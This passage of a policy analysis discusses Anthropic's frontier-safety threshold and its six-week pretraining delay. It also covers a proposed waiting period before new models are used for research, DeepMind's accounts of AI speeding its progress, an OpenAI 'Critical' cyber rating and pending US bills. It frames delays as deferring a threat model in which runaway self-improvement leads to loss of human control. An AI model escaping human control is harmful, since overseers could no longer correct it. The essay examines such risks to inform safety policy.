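The policy sets no deadlines counted from the day the threshold is met. Anthropic completed one of the measures before that day. It reached its goal for finding flaws in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy calls for a full risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027.

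Anthropic firmly promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it is about to develop a model that crosses the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither situation seems to hold in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes the first unlikely, and few people would claim that every competitor has contained the risk.

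The policy therefore required work and disclosure but apparently no slowdown. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, and says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

### What Anthropic did

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better security and alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend). It had moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company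 had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems and paused the general release of new frontier models, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

These steps came within three weeks of the declaration, but the threshold probably did not cause them. The announcement of the delay gives a "higher standard of safety" as the reason and does not mention the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued for slower progress in September. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. The same concern about acceleration probably led to both the declaration and the delay.

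In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share documents, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development by itself. The delay a month later counts against that prediction, because Anthropic did slow it, though not for long. The shares rose that day, so investors did not punish the company immediately.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A company three months ahead would give up almost half its lead. But the time is meant for safety work, and six weeks is only about 8 per cent of the 17 months of safety research in Gan's scenario. It also would not cancel the acceleration. If AI improves at twice the old rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress that year as in a full year at the old rate.

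In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how much delay the shorter wait of 14 days could add. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control. Six waits would then delay that loss by 84 days, assuming that nothing else advances in the meantime. Researchers could keep working with older models during the waits, so the delay could be shorter.

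Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which a public agency could lengthen. The same calculation then gives 12 to 18 months, roughly as long as safety research takes in Gan's scenario. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project that Amodei's proposed steps go in the right direction but not far enough. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than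 that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Lifland and Amodei both want the risk to be very small, but disagree about how long alignment will take and what China would do. A more exact threshold would not settle either question, though it could settle how long a company waits after reaching a given point. The waiting period has an advantage over the older kind of commitment because it begins when training ends, which is easier to establish than whether AI has doubled the pace of research. However, only the company currently judges whether a model "advances the frontier".

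### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Other companies' statements are just as hard to compare. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and DeepMind attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

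The two statements could both be true. Suppose that, without AI, a laboratory's progress would have fallen to 70 per cent of its former rate as the easy improvements ran out, and that AI supplied the missing 30 per cent. The index would rise as steadily as before, although AI was a major factor in the gains. The laboratory would not have reached the threshold under Anthropic's July definition, but it might have under a definition based on how much AI contributes. If a government asked every company whether AI was speeding up its research, it could compare the answers only if it also specified the measure.

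### A "Critical" rating and three bills

In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had passed its hardest cyber test. It said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The April 2025 version of that framework required safeguards for such models during development as well as before release. A model with this rating can still be sold, and GPT-6.2 Astra has been on the market since mid-November.

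A law could replace companies' own promises with obligations that bind their competitors too. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which had passed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

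If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to. The 18 months also start only when the bill becomes law. A company can postpone a training run immediately, because it doesn't have to build anything first, but its decision doesn't bind other companies.

Congress could shorten the public lead time as the city in the sea-defence example did, by finishing the slow work before the trigger. It could set up the regulator, place the evaluators and agree on a measure of progress now, but leave the power to limit growth unused until the evaluators report that the threshold is near. Companies would then know that the same limit would apply to their rivals, which would remove much of the reason Anthropic gives for not promising to stop alone. The limit would still not apply to developers outside the United States.
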